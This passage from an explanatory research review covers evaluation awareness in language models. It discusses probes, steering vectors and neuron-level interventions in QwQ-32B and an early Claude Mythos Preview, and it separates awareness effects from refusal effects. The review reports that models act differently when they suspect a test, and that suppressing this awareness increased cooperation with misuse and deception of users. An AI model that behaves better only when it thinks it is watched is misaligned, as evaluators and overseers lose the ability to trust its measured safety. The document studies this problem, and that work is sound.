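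Zhuang and Aranguri also steered the model and looked at the answers that still mentioned a test. Those that described a test of abilities complied more often than those that described a test of safety. The gap was 32 points without steering, 46 with steering towards awareness and 24 with steering away from it. They point out that these changes in the gap have no clear causal meaning, because steering also changes which answers mention a test. Whether an answer mentions a test may also depend on whatever else influences refusal.

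### Words, probes and unspoken awareness

Removing mentions of a test from a model's reasoning does not always remove the behaviour that accompanies them. Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, used models trained to add type hints, a kind of label in Python code, more often in test-like settings. They resampled one model's reasoning until it contained no detectable mention of a test, and the model still used type hints more often in test-like settings, by 7.0 percentage points. In a second, smaller model, the remaining gap was 65.3 points.

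Evaluation awareness is hard to measure when a model doesn't voice it. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) trained probes on six models to distinguish test prompts from ordinary conversations. Each probe had an AUROC above 0.7 at its best layer. But a probe's score for a prompt hardly predicted whether the model would mention a test, with correlations below 0.19 at every layer. In four of the six models, a random direction did at least as well. There was little to predict, though, because at least 93.9 per cent of each model's outputs showed no sign of awareness.

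When Heidari and colleagues steered along the probe's direction, the models mentioned tests more, by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3 at the most effective settings. The intervention worked although the correlation was almost absent, the opposite of the pattern in the by-products described earlier.

Donnelly and colleagues used their § sign to test methods of detecting unspoken awareness. They tried ten linear probes, 22 readouts that translate activations into likely words, and a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. None reliably predicted when the sign would appear, which weakens experiments that depend on measuring unspoken awareness.

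### Inhibiting awareness in Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic tested how awareness of being evaluated or monitored affects behaviour by changing the internal activity of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. The researchers made three vectors from contrasting prompts. One contrasted agents that recognise a test with agents that do not, another contrasted monitored outputs with unmonitored ones, and the third contrasted agents that behave differently when observed with agents that do not. The researchers subtracted each vector from the model's activity during automated audits, in which another AI system plays out scenarios designed to provoke bad behaviour. For comparison, they used vectors made from neutral pairs, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it.

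Inhibiting any of the three vectors made the model mention tests less often and moderately increased its misaligned behaviour. Cooperation with human misuse rose most. Cooperation with harmful system prompts and deception of users rose less, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for deception. Self-preservation and power-seeking changed little. Even with the vectors inhibited, the model misbehaved less than two earlier Claude models did without steering.

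The neutral vectors had weaker or nonsignificant effects, so disturbing the model does not by itself explain the result. But the experiment measures a total effect, which could arise by more than one route. Vectors for tests and monitoring may overlap with representations of harm or refusal, since many of the tests described in models' training data involve harmful requests. The largest change, in cooperation with misuse, could occur because the model no longer represents the situation as a test or because its tendency to refuse has weakened.

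Correlations in the final version do not support awareness as the route. Anthropic found unspoken awareness especially often in certain scenarios, such as when the model faces a shutdown, but saw no obvious difference in the model's alignment scores in those scenarios. This is only weak evidence against an effect, because the scenarios differed in many other ways.

The same problem arises in other models. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes an experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in which suppressing a feature for "fake or suspicious content" reduced mentions of tests and increased misaligned behaviour. Suspicious content is a reason for caution whether or not it is part of a test, so the feature may affect behaviour without going through test awareness. Donnelly and colleagues note that in *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025), steering test awareness changed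 safety-relevant behaviour by different amounts, and in different directions, depending on the model.

### Does the effect pass through awareness?

Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the routes in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal Through Neuron-Level Intervention* by studying individual neurons in the reasoning model QwQ-32B. A neuron's activity is one number inside an MLP, and the neuron adds a fixed vector to the layer's output in proportion to that number. The researchers picked neurons whose activity differed between sentences that mention a test and the other sentences in the same reasoning, then held each neuron at its average activity in those other sentences.

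This made the model mention tests less and refuse less. Feng and colleagues consider three routes to the drop in refusal:

- The reasoning no longer contains remarks about a test, and the final answer depends on the reasoning.
- The intervention weakens unspoken awareness.
- The neurons also feed a refusal direction, and fixing them reduces that input directly.

Mentions and refusals turned out to be easy to pull apart. In a set of harmful tasks for AI agents, the model refused 31.0 per cent of the time and mentioned a test 14.0 per cent of the time. Steering away from an awareness direction and fixing 10,000 neurons had almost the same effect on refusal, but very different effects on mentions:

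| Condition | Refused | Mentioned a test |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 31.0% | 14.0% |
| Steering away from awareness | 23.1% | 11.0% |
| 10,000 neurons fixed | 22.3% | 1.5% |

Holding only 1,000 neurons fixed greatly reduced mentions but left refusal close to its usual level. If the missing mentions were the main route, refusal should have fallen too.

A more direct test used about 400 questions from SorryBench, a set of unsafe requests, in each of three runs. Feng and colleagues kept only questions for which the reasoning mentioned no test either with or without the intervention, so the intervention could not have lowered refusals by removing such remarks. Fixing 30,000 chosen neurons still lowered the refusal rate from 0.565 to 0.464, while fixing the same number of random neurons lowered it only to 0.545. Most of the fall must therefore have come from internal changes specific to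 the chosen neurons.

They also tried the reverse, keeping a remark about a test in the reasoning and holding the neurons' activity fixed only after it. The refusal rate fell by at most 2.2 percentage points. But the model refused about 95 per cent of these requests anyway, so the experiment had little chance of detecting a small direct effect.

### Holding the refusal component fixed

To measure the third route, Feng and colleagues ran a version of the intervention that leaves the refusal component alone. If fixing the neurons changes a layer's output by a vector Δ, and r is that layer's refusal direction, with length 1, they applied the ablation formula to the change itself:

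Δ − (Δ·r)r

For example, if Δ = (−3, 1) and r = (1, 0), the full intervention lowers the refusal component by 3, while the modified one changes the output by (0, 1) and leaves that component unchanged. Any difference in refusal between the two must come from the part of Δ along r. Mentions of a test stayed rare under both versions.

With 10,000 neurons fixed, the refusal rate on SorryBench was 0.597 without intervention, 0.540 with the full version and 0.573 with the refusal component preserved. Of the 5.7-point fall, preserving the component gave back 3.3 points, or 57 per cent. Feng and colleagues divided the remaining 2.4 points according to whether the original reasoning had mentioned a test. The table shows each part's share of the fall, with 95 per cent intervals in brackets:

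| Neurons fixed | Fall in refusal | Answers that had mentioned a test | Other answers | Refusal component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 3.1 points | 10% (−9 to 31) | 39% (−7 to 87) | 51% (0 to 97) |
| 10,000 | 5.7 points | 4% (−6 to 12) | 39% (16 to 62) | 57% (35 to 83) |
| 20,000 | 9.3 points | 5% (−2 to 11) | 47% (32 to 63) | 48% (31 to 64) |

Feng and colleagues attribute the first share, 4 to 10 per cent, to the missing text. They treat it as an upper limit because the intervention also weakens unspoken awareness in those answers. The middle share, 39 to 47 per cent, is their upper limit for the effect of unspoken awareness, because it also includes the effects of all other internal changes.

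The rarity of the model's remarks about being tested only partly explains the small share for the text. The model mentioned a test in 108 of 1,320 answers (about 8 per cent) and refused in about 94 per cent of those, compared with about 57 per cent of the rest. If the remarks caused this difference, removing them should have lowered the overall refusal rate by about 3 points (0.08 × 37). With 10,000 neurons fixed and the refusal component preserved, the fall in refusals among these answers contributed only about 0.2 points, and the interval reaches no higher than 0.7. Most of the correlation between mentioning a test and refusing in this model therefore seems to have another source.

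### What the split assumes

The division between the other two routes is less certain because it depends on how well the refusal direction isolates refusal. Feng and colleagues found a direction for each layer from refused and answered requests, but did not test separately whether each one affects refusal.

If the refused requests also looked more like tests, the direction contains some awareness, and preserving the direction preserves that awareness too. The refusal component's share would then be too large, and unspoken awareness could account for more than the supposed limit of 39 to 47 per cent. If refusal also depends on other directions, the share is too small, because some of the refusal component is counted in the middle column. The split also depends on whether each layer has its own direction. Using one direction for every layer instead gave the refusal component shares of 35 per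 cent with 10,000 neurons and 55 per cent with 20,000.

Some independent evidence suggests that the neurons contribute to refusal. Feng and colleagues compared the vector that each neuron adds to the output with the refusal direction in its layer. Vectors closely aligned with that direction were four to six times as common among the chosen neurons as among random ones. However, only 111 of the 30,000 neurons had such vectors, and some of these pointed towards refusal while others pointed away from it.

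The limits also assume that the routes' effects add up and that every route lowers refusal. If refusal requires both a suspicion of a test and a strong refusal component, restoring the component after removing the suspicion will recover less than its full contribution. If losing awareness made the model refuse more in some answers, the 4 to 10 per cent would no longer be an upper limit on the text's contribution. A different order of edits, such as removing only the refusal component, would show how much the result depends on these assumptions.

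We also don't know how much awareness the intervention removed. When the researchers fixed 30,000 neurons, the score on a probe for unspoken awareness fell by 1.98 units, measured on prompts before any reasoning had begun. But fixing random neurons also lowered it, by 1.07 units. Since the methods that Donnelly and colleagues tested could not reliably detect unspoken awareness either, nobody can yet say how much of the middle share is due to unspoken awareness.

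### Claims that a state makes a model do something

Feng and colleagues' split shows that an intervention aimed at awareness can lower refusal largely by another route, and Anthropic's random vectors could not have detected that. The split applies only to QwQ-32B and one set of requests, so it doesn't show that the vectors used on Claude Mythos Preview contain a refusal component.

The same problem arises outside studies of awareness. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026), steering changed what models said about themselves mainly by affecting how they answer questions, although altered attitudes could have produced the same change. Removing twelve "shortcut" directions, which represented general habits of responding, abolished the effect. The median share of the effect that remained was −0.11, compared with 0.99 after removing twelve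 random directions.

"State X makes the model do Y" is therefore a claim that X is a mediator, but a change in Y after an edit aimed at X shows only the total effect of that edit. To support the claim, a researcher also needs evidence that the edit changed X, and that Y stays much the same when the edit is made but X is held at its original value. The second requirement is harder to meet because the researcher must measure X well enough to confirm that it was held. No such measurement exists yet for unspoken awareness. Feng and colleagues instead held the rival route fixed, which is possible only for rivals that someone has thought of and can locate.

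The difference matters to developers who use such edits to estimate how a model will behave when it doesn't suspect a test. In the 10,000-neuron experiment, attributing the whole fall in refusal to awareness would imply that awareness had raised the refusal rate by 5.7 points. With the refusal component held fixed, the estimate is at most 2.4 points, provided the refusal direction doesn't itself represent awareness.
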